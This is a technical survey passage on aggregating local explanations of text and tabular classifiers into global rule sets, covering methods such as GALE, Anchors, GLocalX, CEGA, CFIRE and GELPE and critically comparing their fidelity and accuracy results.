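"Great" goes first because it covers four reviews. "Rude" is next because it adds three more, while "cold, soup" would add two and "friendly" and "delicious" one each. Each of the three remaining anchors would now add one review, and choosing "friendly" brings the total to eight.

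The best possible set is "friendly", "delicious" and "rude", which covers nine. The greedy method missed it because "great" looked best at the start. Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2016, when they introduced the pick for LIME, that the greedy choice always achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The LIME version picks texts instead of rules, and tries to cover the words with the highest total importance.

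On the re-arrest data, where the source model was a set of 400 decision trees, a random anchor covered 4.8% of the test cases on average. Ten picked anchors together covered about 50%, which is a big improvement for ten rules but leaves about half the cases without one.

### Adding up LIME scores

Instead of picking explanations, one can pool the scores from all of them and rank the words. The LIME version of the submodular pick already needs such a ranking, and in 2019 van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested it against two alternatives. They called the approach GALE. If $W_{ij}$ is the LIME weight of word $j$ in text $i$, and $n_j$ is the number of texts where that weight is not zero, the three scores are

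$$I_j^{\text{LIME}}=\sqrt{\sum_i|W_{ij}|},\qquad I_j^{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i|W_{ij}|,\qquad I_j^{\text{hom}}=\Bigl(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\Bigr)I_j^{\text{LIME}}$$

$H_j$ is the entropy of the word's importance across the classes. It is high if the word matters equally for every class and low if it matters for only one. The third score, homogeneity-weighted importance, therefore favours words tied to a single class.

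Suppose "the" has a tiny weight in 900 reviews, half of them positive and half negative, while "superb" and the name "Lisbon" appear only in positive reviews.

| Word | Reviews | Weight in each | LIME importance | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 0.02 | 4.24 | 0.02 | 0 |
| superb | 10 | 0.60 | 2.45 | 0.60 | 2.45 |
| Lisbon | 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

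LIME importance ranks "the" first because the word is common, and the average ranks "Lisbon" first based on a single review. Only the third score ranks "superb" first.

Van der Linden and colleagues used two neural networks. One sorted 3,000 sentences from film, product and business reviews into positive and negative, with 85% accuracy. The other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with about 75% accuracy. To find out whether the top-ranked words mattered to the models, they deleted words from each test document in the order of the global ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell:

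$$\text{AOPC}_K=\frac{1}{K+1}\,\underset{i}{\text{avg}}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[f(x_i)-f(x_i^{(k)})\bigr]$$

Here $x_i^{(k)}$ is document $i$ without its $k$ highest-ranked words. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after one deletion and to 0.5 after two, the score is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.23.

LIME importance did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and its first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. Averaging and homogeneity weighting both did clearly better. Averaging was slightly ahead on sentiment, while homogeneity weighting was better at identifying the most influential words in the newsgroup posts. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that averaging suits two classes but not 20, because a word that is decisive for one topic may have low weights in posts on the others.

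All three scores use absolute values, which is a serious drawback for writing rules. A word with a weight of +0.4 in half its texts and −0.4 in the other half gets the same average as one that always has +0.4. The researchers also ranked words separately for each class, using only the texts that the model assigned to that class. Even those lists can include words that counted against the class, because the scores still ignore the sign.

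### Speeding up anchors for a whole corpus

Pooling anchors instead of LIME weights gives a simple count of how often each word was an anchor, but it takes a lot of computation. To decide whether one word is an anchor, the program must use a language model to fill in many altered copies of the document, then run the classifier on each. If every word needed 100 copies, 10,000 documents of 30 words would require 30 million classifier runs. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) reports that the public Anchors code took almost two days to process 10,000 documents. Better code still took more than an hour, which is too slow for someone exploring a model interactively.

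Mor and colleagues considered only single-word anchors and looked for the 20 most important words for each class. Their main score compares a word's share of all anchors with its share of all non-anchors. With their settings, it ranks words by

$$2\times(\text{share of anchors})-(\text{share of non-anchors})$$

A common word that makes up 2% of the anchors and 3% of the non-anchors scores 0.01. A rarer word that makes up 1% of the anchors and 0.1% of the non-anchors scores 0.019, so it ranks higher even though it was an anchor half as often.

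They sped up the search in several ways:

| Shortcut | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Skip words that could not reach the top 20 even if they were anchors in every remaining document | 30% to 40% less running time |
| Draw each replacement word from 50 suggestions instead of 500 | Faster, with equal or better quality |
| Accept less certainty about each anchor | Faster, usually with better quality |
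| Lower the precision threshold for words that have often been anchors | Faster, with the largest loss of quality |
| Ignore stop words and words with fewer than five occurrences | Much faster, with negligible loss |

Together, the shortcuts made the computation up to 30 times faster and left about 80% of the top words unchanged. Mor and colleagues call the loss of quality very mild, but they describe it inconsistently, saying in one comparison that the combined shortcuts generally did no harm and in another that they generally lowered the score.

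Ignoring stop words may also do more harm than their measure shows. For non-spam toy reviews, the two highest-ranked words were "not" and "but" when stop words were allowed, and "small" and "broke" when they were removed. Someone writing rules would want to keep "not", since it can reverse the meaning of other words.

Mor and colleagues measured quality with a version of the deletion test from GALE, but reached different conclusions. Averaging did worst because it filled the lists with rare words such as "narrower" and "tipping", while the square-root score did about as well as their new score. The change in the test probably explains much of the difference. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words in every document, so a few rare words at the top of the ranking did little harm. Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 listed words, and if those words are rare, most documents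 contain none of them. The second test is more relevant to a short published list.

They also showed that the listed words can change a classifier's output. When they added "People should support others more" to coronavirus tweets not labelled positive, accuracy fell by 62%. When they used "back" instead of "support", it fell by 1%. They wrote the sentences by hand around words from the top ten, so other listed words may have weaker effects. This is still better evidence than a high count because it comes from changing the text.

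*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) saves time by reusing general rules from earlier explanations. For a similar new text, it replaces each word in a stored rule with the closest word in that text, then adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. This sped up explanations of the language model Llama 3 8B by a factor of 8.74. Gradients can save even more time when the network's internals are available. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) reports that 1,000 explanations took about 50 minutes using gradient times input, compared with roughly 80 hours using LIME. For simple neural networks over word frequencies, Lopardo and colleagues found that anchors overlapped substantially with the words that had the largest gradients, after rarer words were given more weight.

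### Rules about how scores behave

A ranking reduces each word's scores to one number and hides how much they vary from text to text. In *ExSum*, Zhou and colleagues instead write rules that predict a range for the scores of a group of words. Each rule states which words it applies to and the range in which their scores should fall. Three measures describe its quality:

- **Coverage** is the share of all words in the corpus to which the rule applies.
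- **Validity** is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range.
- **Sharpness** is one minus the probability that a randomly chosen word's score would fall in that range.

Sharpness is necessary because a rule that predicts "between −1 and 1" is always valid but uninformative. The rule that generalised from "memorable" had a sharpness of 99.8% but was almost never valid. Widening its range to make it valid reduced its sharpness to 28.6%.

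A more successful rule covers negation words such as "not", "no" and "nothing". It predicts a score between −1 and 0.002, meaning the word pushes the classifier towards "negative" or has almost no effect. It covers 1.2% of words, with 89.5% validity and 65.1% sharpness. The researchers kept this range although it narrowly missed their target of 90% validity. Reaching the target would have meant raising the upper limit to 0.1, which would have reduced sharpness to 11%.

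The table shows some of the nine rules they wrote for this classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model with 95.6% accuracy, using SHAP scores.

| Words covered | Predicted range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
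| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| All nine rules, new sentences | – | 100% | 89.4% | 26.2% |

If several rules apply to a word, the one with the highest priority is used. The full set is valid for 89.4% of words in new sentences, but its sharpness is low, because random scores would fall in the predicted ranges about 74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues accept that this is only a crude understanding of the model. Building the set by hand took them about three hours. Automatically creating a separate range for every word in 30 explained sentences produced more than 500 rules, which covered less than 60% of words.

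SHAP scores are additive, so someone could in principle predict a sentence's label by adding up the ranges for all its words, but the total would usually be too uncertain to show whether the output was positive or negative. Ten stop words alone could contribute anything from −0.7 to 1.2, on a scale where the largest single score is 1.

### When listed words conflict

Word lists have a similar problem. In the toy reviews that Mor and colleagues studied, "loved" is among the top ten words for spam and "broke" is among the top ten for genuine reviews, so the lists can't classify "My son loved it but it broke". Comparing the two words' scores wouldn't help, because each score is relative to the other words for the same class. The lists also can't classify a review that contains none of their words, or express a condition such as "'good' without 'not'".

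Adding a threshold, a default class and a method for combining the scores would create a new classifier, whose fidelity and accuracy would need testing. Neither GALE nor Mor and colleagues' study includes such a test, so there is no accuracy gap to report for either.

Extra word lists can supply some context. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains a system that detects machine-written customer messages. Its method keeps a separate word list for each thing a message can do, such as stating a preferred hotel area, and combines the relevant lists for each new message. A neural network still makes the decision, and the combined list helps a person understand it.

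A set of anchors is closer to a rule set, because each anchor states its conditions and an output. Two anchors can still disagree about the same text. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely, since each anchor is precise and the selection method favours anchors that overlap little. If it does happen, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. This advice suits a person reading explanations, but a program that replaces the model needs a tie-break and a default class.

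## Merging local rules that overlap or contradict each other

A tie-break decides which rule applies when two conflict, but it leaves both in the set, so readers still have to reconcile them. Merging algorithms instead combine rules that agree, narrow rules that conflict and drop rules that add little. Researchers have tested the most developed of these algorithms on tables, with columns such as age and income, and on graphs, which are collections of linked items. None of the main studies covers a neural classifier of ordinary text. Some of the steps would work unchanged on words, but others would fail.

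### How GLocalX merges rules

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start from one local rule for each row of a table. The rules come from LORE, an explainer that fits a small decision tree to invented rows near the original one. GLocalX then merges them step by step:

1. Treat each local rule as a rule set of its own.
2. Measure how similar each pair of sets is by the rows they cover. If $E_i$ covers the rows $C_i$, the similarity is $|C_i\cap C_j|/|C_i\cup C_j|$.
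3. Take the most similar pair and a random batch of 128 rows. Wherever rules from the two sets cover the same row, "join" them if their outcomes agree and "cut" one of them if not.
4. Keep the merged set if it scores at least as well as the two separate sets on a criterion that weighs fidelity against rule length. If it doesn't, try the next most similar pair.
5. Repeat until no merge passes.
6. Keep only the rules with the highest fidelity.

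If several of the final rules match a new row, the most accurate one decides. Rows that match none get the majority class.

Joining two rules makes them more general. If both rules mention a column, the joined rule accepts any value that either accepted. If only one mentions it, the joined rule drops that condition. For example, "if age is at least 50 and the job is office clerk, deny the loan" and "if age is at least 40, deny the loan" become "if age is at least 40, deny the loan".

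Cutting keeps the rule with higher fidelity unchanged and subtracts its ranges from the other rule, column by column. This can remove far more than the overlap. In an example from the paper, the higher-fidelity rule denies loans of at least 10,000 to unemployed people aged 25 or over, and the other rule accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. The two rules don't overlap, because one applies only to unemployed people and the other only to managers. Yet after the cut, the second rule covers only managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000, so a 40-year-old manager who wants 20,000 no longer matches either rule.

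### A merge over words

Setzu and colleagues leave text for future work, so this example is invented. A model sorts customer messages into "complaint" and "other", and two local rules output "complaint". Rule A requires "refund" and "late" and covers 20 messages in the batch. Rule B requires "refund" and "broken" and covers 15. Ten messages contain all three words, so the rules together cover 25 messages and their similarity is 10/25, or 0.4. Joining the rules keeps only the condition they share, which gives "if 'refund' is present, output 'complaint'".

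The joined rule covers 40 messages, 15 of which previously got the default class, "other". If the model labels 12 of those 15 complaints, the merge corrects 12 disagreements and creates 3, so fidelity on the batch rises by 9/128, or 7 percentage points. If the model labels only 5 of them complaints, fidelity falls by 4 points, but the rules still get shorter.

GLocalX settles such cases with the Bayesian information criterion, usually written $k\ln n-2\ln L$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $k$ measures complexity and $\ln L$ measures fit. Lower scores are better. Setzu and colleagues use average rule length for complexity and fidelity for fit. If they otherwise kept the usual form, the score would almost always depend mainly on rule length. With 128 examples, shortening the rules from two conditions to one would lower the score by $\ln 128$, or about 4.9, while losing 4 percentage points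 of fidelity would raise it by only 0.08.

The join works here because the rules share a word. If one rule tests only for "rude" and another only for "dull", joining them would remove both conditions and leave a rule that matches every message. Rules for tables often share columns because tables have few of them, but rules for text often have no words in common. A version for text would have to block merges between such rules or keep their words as alternatives ("rude" or "dull").

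The cut has a different problem. Suppose a more faithful rule outputs "other" when "refund" and "thanks" are both present. Both rules require "refund", so subtracting one condition from the other leaves no messages. Instead of subtracting, it would be sensible to add "and 'thanks' is absent" to the complaint rule. The similarity measure, the final filter and the tie-break would work unchanged because they only count texts.

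### GLocalX against rules learned globally

Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with three learners trained directly on the source model's outputs: CPAR, which produces rules, a full decision tree, and a tree with at most four levels. They also tested all the local rules unmerged. The table shows fidelity, with the listed size in brackets.

| Data and source model | GLocalX | CPAR | Full tree | Small tree | All local rules |
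|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 91.2% (5) | 92.9% (100) | 91.7% (1,068) | 90.8% (28) | 88.0% (6,838) |
| Re-arrest, neural network | 75.9% (3) | 82.1% (69) | 78.9% (1,014) | 78.0% (30) | 62.7% (1,515) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 85.4% (26) | 85.0% (221) | 85.3% (976) | 83.6% (28) | 79.4% (2,013) |
| Credit, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 77.3% (18) | 83.0% (76) | 79.6% (28) | 76.6% (210) |

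On the income data, GLocalX's five merged rules scored within 2 points of CPAR's hundred rules, but on the re-arrest data its three rules scored 6 points lower than CPAR. The tree sizes seem to be counts of branches rather than rules, since a four-level tree with two-way tests can have up to 30 branches but only 16 rules, one per path. The small trees therefore probably had about 15 rules each, which narrows GLocalX's advantage over them.

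The unmerged rules did worst on all four rows, so collecting local rules is not enough. Their scores may also be close to those of a majority baseline, which always gives the network's most common output. In four of the eight comparisons in the full study, the unmerged rules had exactly the same fidelity as a version of GLocalX that had no access to the real data and kept at most ten rules. This would happen if both gave the most common output almost every time. The study doesn't report a majority baseline, but if it is 88.0% for the income network, GLocalX's five rules beat it by about 3 points.

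For the income network, a final filter that kept the top quarter of the rules gave 53 rules and 87.2% fidelity, while one that kept only the top twentieth gave 10 rules and 91.1%. Setzu and colleagues suggest that some poor rules remain after merging because they happened to do well on one batch.

Merging doesn't remove every overlap either. The paper prints six rules that copy a random forest on the re-arrest data with 86% fidelity. Three are special cases of other rules in the set that predict the same outcome. Two of the others predict opposite outcomes for a man under 45 with at least four prior offences and a short time in prison. The outcome labels also look swapped, because the rules link many prior offences to no re-arrest.

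Setzu and colleagues conclude that there is often no need to trade accuracy for simplicity. The fidelity results give this some support, but the accuracy results do not. On average over the source models, GLocalX's rules were 79.2% accurate on the income data, while the small trees were 89.4% accurate. The small trees were also more accurate on the other three data sets.

The accuracy gap is uncertain because the paper gives two different accuracies for the source models. On the income data, the models average 80.1% in one place and 86.3% in another, so the rules lost either 0.9 or 7.1 points. On the re-arrest data, the small trees' reported accuracy is 86.8%, at least 19 points above that of the models they copied. But their reported average fidelity of 83.9% allows a difference of at most 16.1 points, so these figures can't all be right. The reported results therefore don't show whether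 the rules could replace the models.

### Mining explanations for frequent combinations

An alternative to merging rules in pairs is to find features that often appear together in local explanations. This suits text well because the words an explanation marks in a document already form a set.

*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) introduced CEGA, which writes each local explanation as a list of its important features plus the predicted class. The standard Apriori algorithm then finds combinations that occur often, and CEGA can turn these into two kinds of rule. A discriminative rule has the usual form, "if these conditions hold, the class is X", and its confidence is $P(\text{class}\mid\text{conditions})$. A characteristic rule reverses this to "if the class is X, these conditions hold", with confidence $P(\text{conditions}\mid\text{class})$.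 To classify a new case, CEGA uses the naive Bayes formula to combine the matching rules as pieces of evidence.

The test used 20 two-class tables. The source models were XGBoost classifiers, which add up many decision trees, so they were not neural networks. CEGA and GLocalX both started from Anchors rules. These are averages over the 20 tables:

| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
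| Anchors | 91.0% | 147 | 99% |
| GLocalX | 70.6% | 27 | 42% |
| CEGA, characteristic rules | 88.6% | 7.5 | 99% |

CEGA's fidelity was about 2 points lower than that of Anchors, but it used a twentieth as many rules. GLocalX did much worse than in its own study, but the comparison was probably unfair. On one data set, its rules covered 4% of the cases and its fidelity was 18%. With two classes, fidelity that low is possible only if most of the uncovered cases were given the rarer label. By default, GLocalX gives uncovered cases the majority label, which would have scored far higher.

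With SHAP as the local explainer, characteristic rules averaged 89.2% fidelity with 12 rules, and discriminative rules averaged 83.7% with 110. Alkhatib and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule format. However, they tuned the confidence threshold for characteristic rules to maximise fidelity and fixed it at 100% for discriminative rules, so some of the difference may come from the tuning.

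Characteristic rules are also easy to misread. On the credit data, one rule links "bad" to loans for education with 99.3% confidence, and another links it to loans for new cars with 98.7%. Education and new cars can't each account for nearly all bad loans. Both figures can be this high because confidence describes the explanations rather than the loans. If the absence of "education" counts towards "good" in an explanation, CEGA adds "education" to the list for "bad", even when the loan was for something else. Applied to text, this step would add words that the text doesn't contain.

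*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) uses closed frequent itemsets, which avoid much of the repetition in ordinary frequent combinations of features. A combination is closed if adding any other feature would make it less frequent. If explanations always mark "customer" and "service" together, then "customer", "service" and the pair are equally frequent, but only the pair is closed. In a small example from the paper, 19 frequent combinations reduce to 7 closed ones without losing information.

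For each class, CFIRE finds the closed combinations of features that occur in at least 1% of the explanations. For each combination, it then draws the smallest box (a range for each feature) around the cases whose explanations contain it. If the box also contains cases from other classes, a decision tree splits it. Finally, CFIRE picks boxes greedily until they cover the class, much like the submodular pick for anchors.

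Müller and colleagues tested it on 700 small neural networks, 50 for each of 14 tables. These are average F1 scores against the networks' outputs, with the average number of rules in brackets:

| Method | Seven two-class tables | Seven multi-class tables |
|---|---|---|
| CFIRE | 85.9 (10) | 72.3 (18) |
| CEGA | 37.0 (22) | – |
| Anchors, same limit on rules as CFIRE | 54.4 (9) | 62.4 (16) |
| Anchors, no limit | 87.0 (30) | 75.6 (28) |

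CFIRE came close to unlimited Anchors with far fewer rules. It failed to give better-than-chance rules for every class on 13 of the 700 networks, compared with 65 for unlimited Anchors. Part of its success comes from trying three local explainers and keeping the best result, since the explainers often disagree. The study doesn't report the rules' accuracy on the true labels, so the accuracy gap between the rules and the networks is unknown.

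The data set closest to text is Spambase, whose columns mostly record how often certain words and characters occur in emails. CFIRE scored 87 on it with about 9 rules, and CEGA scored 29 with about 8. In its own study, CEGA had scored 90 on the same data with 8 rules. The source models and settings differed, so both CEGA scores could be right, but GLocalX and CEGA each did far better in their inventors' tests than in a competitor's. An independent comparison on text would be more useful than another test in which a method's inventors report that it wins.

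CFIRE's mining and greedy selection would work on words, but its boxes might not. If the features record only whether a word is present, every text whose explanation includes "great" and "food" contains both words. The box is then a single point, and the tree has nothing to split. CFIRE could not add the condition that "not" is absent unless the local explainer also marked absent words.

### Rules for different classes that match the same input

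Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, define negative overlap as two rules with different outcomes that the same input could satisfy. They found it in about half of the possible pairs of rules from the rule learner Orange, and in 99% of those from Boomer, which combines conflicting rules on purpose. Rules from Anchors also overlap this way. A rule explains its own output only when no conflicting rule can match the same input. Otherwise the reader must also check the other rules and the tie-break.

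Word rules are especially prone to negative overlap because words such as "great" and "rude" can always appear in the same review, whereas "age under 30" and "age over 40" can never both be true of the same row in a table. Two word rules are certain not to overlap only if one requires a word to be present and the other requires the same word to be absent.

CFIRE builds the rules for each class separately, so rules for different classes can conflict. In a follow-up paper, *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) counted the test cases that matched rules for more than one class. On a home-loan data set, such cases made up 79.3% of the total with one local explainer, even though the rules' F1 against the network was 87. On Spambase, the share ranged from 6.8% to 49.0%, depending on the explainer.

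They then counted how often each rule won the tie-break on the data used to build the rules, and removed those that won least. Removing only rules that never won cut the average number of rules by 5% to 16% and conflicts by 5% to 21%. Allowing accuracy on the same data to fall by up to 5% cut rules by 31% to 45% and conflicts by 32% to 47%, while average F1 on new data changed by less than 0.1%. The improvement is convincing and takes little computation, and since the method only counts wins, it should work on word rules as well.

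Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, narrow conflicting rules instead of deleting them. They take the neighbouring cases that two contradictory rules share and find the single yes-or-no test that best separates their outcomes. They add that test to the overly general rule, provided the rule still covers the case it was written to explain. On text, this could produce the missing condition, such as "and 'not' is absent", but the method would first need a sensible way to decide which texts are neighbours.

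On six standard tabular data sets, their contradiction score fell by only 10.58% on average, so most of the conflict remained. F1 barely changed, rising by 0.12%. They call this F1 "predictive fidelity", but it compares the rules with the true labels, not with the model's outputs. In a test on coal-mining machinery, they added rules written by experts and changed only the automatic rules that contradicted them. Contradiction fell by 69% and F1 rose by 15.31%, so trusted rules evidently help, at least on this one data set.

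### Why a local guarantee does not survive aggregation

Starting from explanations with a mathematical guarantee might avoid conflicts. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) tried this in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, with a method called AXSGC. Their source model is a simple graph network. On Cora, a collection of 2,708 linked scientific papers, the model blends the words of each paper with those of papers up to two citations away, then adds up one weight per word for each subject.

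An item in an explanation is a word in a particular paper. Let $\delta_{i,c'}$ be how strongly item $i$ favours the predicted class over a rival $c'$. A set of items $S$ is sufficient if, for every rival,

$$\sum_{i\in S}\delta_{i,c'}+\sum_{i\notin S}\min(0,\delta_{i,c'})\ge 0$$

The second sum is the worst case, in which someone erases every other word that helps the predicted class and keeps every word that hurts it. The method starts with all the items and drops each one whose removal doesn't break the inequality. It then records which words remain and how many citations away they are, and trains a decision tree on these records to predict the network's output. The rival method, LogicXGNN, also uses a decision tree, but its conditions concern the structure of a paper's neighbourhood and the network's internal values.

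| Data | Network accuracy | AXSGC fidelity (rules) | LogicXGNN fidelity (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.4% | 90.7% (77) | 78.6% (318) |
| Citeseer | 61.7% | 83.5% (72) | 76.6% (445) |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 99.9% (31) | 69.7% (153) |
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 100% (6) | 100% (4) |

Cavalcante and Rocha don't report the rules' accuracy. Fidelity of 90.7% puts it within 9.3 points of the network's on Cora.

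Like UNRAVEL's gradient conditions, these rules can't be applied without the network, and they reveal part of its prediction. Every word the method keeps favours the predicted class over at least one other class, because a word that doesn't would never help to satisfy the inequality. Any word in the explanation would therefore reveal the prediction if there were only two classes, and with Cora's seven it rules out at least one. LogicXGNN's conditions don't reveal the prediction in this way, which may explain some of AXSGC's 12-point lead on Cora.

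Cavalcante and Rocha state that the global rules have no guarantee. A small invented model shows why. It outputs "complaint" if the weights of the words in a message add up to more than zero, with "refund" at +3, "late" at +1, and "thanks" and "love" at −2 each. "Refund, late, thanks" totals 2, so the model outputs "complaint". "Refund" alone is a sufficient explanation, because erasing "late" still leaves a total of 1. Yet the rule "if 'refund' is present, output 'complaint'" fails on "refund, thanks, love", which totals −1, because the guarantee covered only erasing words from the original message and "love" is a new word.

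The decision tree further weakens the link between the explanations and the rules. Half of Cora's explanations have at least 32 items, while the average rule has about 8 conditions. Each explanation is already minimal, so a rule that tests only some of its items no longer guarantees the prediction, even for the paper the explanation came from. The rules also ignore which neighbouring paper a word came from, although the network gives neighbours different weights.

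A stronger guarantee could still hold after an explanation is turned into a rule. If each explanation's conditions fix the output for every possible input that meets them, no input can satisfy two explanations with different outputs. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) confirms this, but notes that the property is lost when the explanations come from a data set instead of the whole input space. In the invented model, such an explanation would have to require "refund" to be present and "love" absent. With a real vocabulary, it might have to list hundreds of absent words.

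Working from a sample of texts is more practical, but *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) shows that no such method can simultaneously explain every input, keep every explanation minimal and avoid all contradictions. The paper proposes methods that give up minimality, so their explanations may contain unnecessary conditions. Shortening these rules by dropping conditions, as GLocalX's join does, can bring the contradictions back.

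## Language-model classifiers and harm-detection judges

Rules that check for particular words can match a language model's output closely when a few words settle the answer, but they do badly otherwise. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, turned word scores into ordered rules for classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. Their best rules matched the model's output on 94% of YouTube comments when it classified them as spam or legitimate, but on only 63% of tweets about a hurricane when it classified them by moral theme. Rules for newer models that screen for harmful content check for ideas, such as "weapon-making request", instead of words. These rules sometimes match the model much more closely, but some of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a rule set can score well on them by always outputting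 "harmful".

### Seven explainers that disagree

Agiollo and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT on each of nine data sets. Two contained spam (text messages and YouTube comments), one contained questions of six types, and six contained tweets labelled with moral values such as care, cheating and loyalty. They then scored the words in the test texts with seven explainers:

- the gradient on its own
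- gradient times input
- integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual text
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer
- layer-wise attention tracing, which does the same using only the attention weights
- SHAP
- LIME

To compare two explainers, they reduced words to their dictionary forms, so that "hates" and "hated" counted as one word, and averaged each word's scores from each explainer. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the two lists of averages, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship.

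Scores from most pairs of explainers had little or no correlation, even on text-message spam, where BERT had an F1 of 98.7%. The main exceptions were the gradient, gradient times input and relevance propagation, which rely on similar calculations. LIME and SHAP both alter the text and measure how the output changes, but their scores were uncorrelated. In one text message, SHAP gave its highest score to "anti", the gradient to "invest" and relevance propagation to "in".

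How much the explainers disagree depends on whether their scores are added or averaged. When Agiollo and colleagues added the scores, the explainers seemed to agree strongly. The researchers attribute this to word frequency, since totals favour common words whichever explainer produced the scores, as in the GALE rankings. Averages give rare words as much weight as common ones, so noise in the rare words' scores probably lowers the correlations. Leaving out rare words would be a fairer test, but the explainers would probably still disagree, since they also chose different words within single sentences.

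### From word scores to a logic program

GELPE, the method that Agiollo and colleagues propose, builds its rules from one explainer at a time:

1. Average each word's scores and keep the K highest-scoring words for each class, with K between 50 and 250.
2. Add pairs of these words that occur in order within five tokens of each other in the training texts.
3. Record which of the words and pairs each training text contains. If the list includes "animal", "face" and "legs", the sentence "the dog is an animal with four legs" contains "animal", "legs" and the pair "animal … legs", but not "face".
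4. Train a decision tree to predict BERT's output from these records.
5. Turn each path through the tree into a rule. The rules form an ordered list, and the last one is the default.

Unlike UNRAVEL's gradient conditions, these test only whether words are present, so the rules run without BERT.

The table shows the five data sets for which the paper reports fidelity values. The third column gives the best result across all explainers and values of K, and the fourth shows how much the result varied between explainers when K was 50.

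| Task | BERT's F1 | Best fidelity | Fidelity across explainers, K = 50 | Rules in the best set (average conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 98.7% | 91.8% | 86.2% to 87.4% | – |
| YouTube spam | 95.8% | 94.0% | 43.2% to 88.0% | 57 (9.4) |
| Baltimore protest tweets | 64.5% | 95.7% | 90.2% to 95.7% | – |
| US election tweets | 63.1% | 76.8% | 58.9% to 73.6% | 369 (17.9) |
| Hurricane Sandy tweets | 56.9% | 62.6% | 38.6% to 61.2% | – |

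Two of the high scores may be largely due to one class being common. On the text messages, rules built from SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients scored between 86.2% and 86.8% however many words they could use. This would happen if they labelled nearly every message legitimate, in which case the best rules beat the majority baseline by only about 5 points. On the Baltimore tweets, rules from every explainer scored over 90% at every K, although BERT did poorly on the task. BERT may have given most tweets the same label.

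The YouTube result is more convincing. One list of 32 rules treats "org" (from web addresses), "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe" as signs of spam, which is plausible and would be useful to someone checking the filter. But the most faithful list has 57 rules with more than nine conditions each, over 500 in total. For the election tweets, the best list has about 6,600 conditions, too many for anyone to read. A list of 16 short rules, built from SHAP, had 70.5% fidelity on the same tweets, so the best list needed more than 350 extra rules to gain 6 points of fidelity.

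The rules disagree with the original model on 4% to 37% of texts, so Agiollo and colleagues overstate the match when they describe the logic program as equivalent to the model. They don't report the rules' accuracy against the correct labels. The YouTube rules have 94% fidelity, so they are at most 6 points less accurate than BERT, but on the hurricane tweets the loss could be up to 37 points.

A small program of rules for YouTube spam used about 0.26 joules per comment, compared with 7.9 for BERT on an ordinary processor. Large programs can use more energy and time than BERT. One for tweets about Black Lives Matter took 0.235 seconds and 13 joules per tweet, while BERT took 0.028 seconds and 3 joules on the same processor.

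### What the choice of explainer changes

With 50 words per class, LIME's words gave 32 rules with 88.0% fidelity on YouTube spam, and gradient times input gave 30 rules with 69.2%. The two rule sets are about the same size and approximate the same model, so the 19-point difference must come mainly from the choice of words. SHAP's words gave 14 rules with 43.2% fidelity, and reversing the output of every rule would have raised that to 56.8%.

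Other comparisons between explainers are less fair because GELPE sets the maximum depth of the tree by

$$\text{depth}=5\cdot\frac{\Lambda}{K\,|Y|}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number of words and pairs available and $|Y|$ is the number of classes. If an explainer's top words rarely occur near each other, there are few pairs and the tree can have only about five levels. This seems to have happened to SHAP on the election tweets, where its trees never had more than 16 rules. Trees built from the plain gradient had between 269 and 422. Some of the difference in fidelity therefore reflects how much room each explainer's tree had.

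Agiollo and colleagues suggest that fidelity can indicate which explainers are more reliable, and they single out LIME. High fidelity means that the chosen words predict BERT's output, but BERT may have relied on other words that usually occur with them, as in the "refund" example. On the Baltimore tweets, the rules from all seven explainers had over 90% fidelity, although most of the explainers' scores were barely correlated with each other.

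This matters less to someone who wants to replace the model, because they can try several explainers and keep the one that gives the best rules, as CFIRE does. Someone auditing the model has a harder problem, because a different explainer could have produced an equally faithful list of rules based on other words. They would do better to build rules from several explainers, look for conditions that recur, and then delete the words in those conditions from real texts to see whether the output changes.

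### From words to concepts

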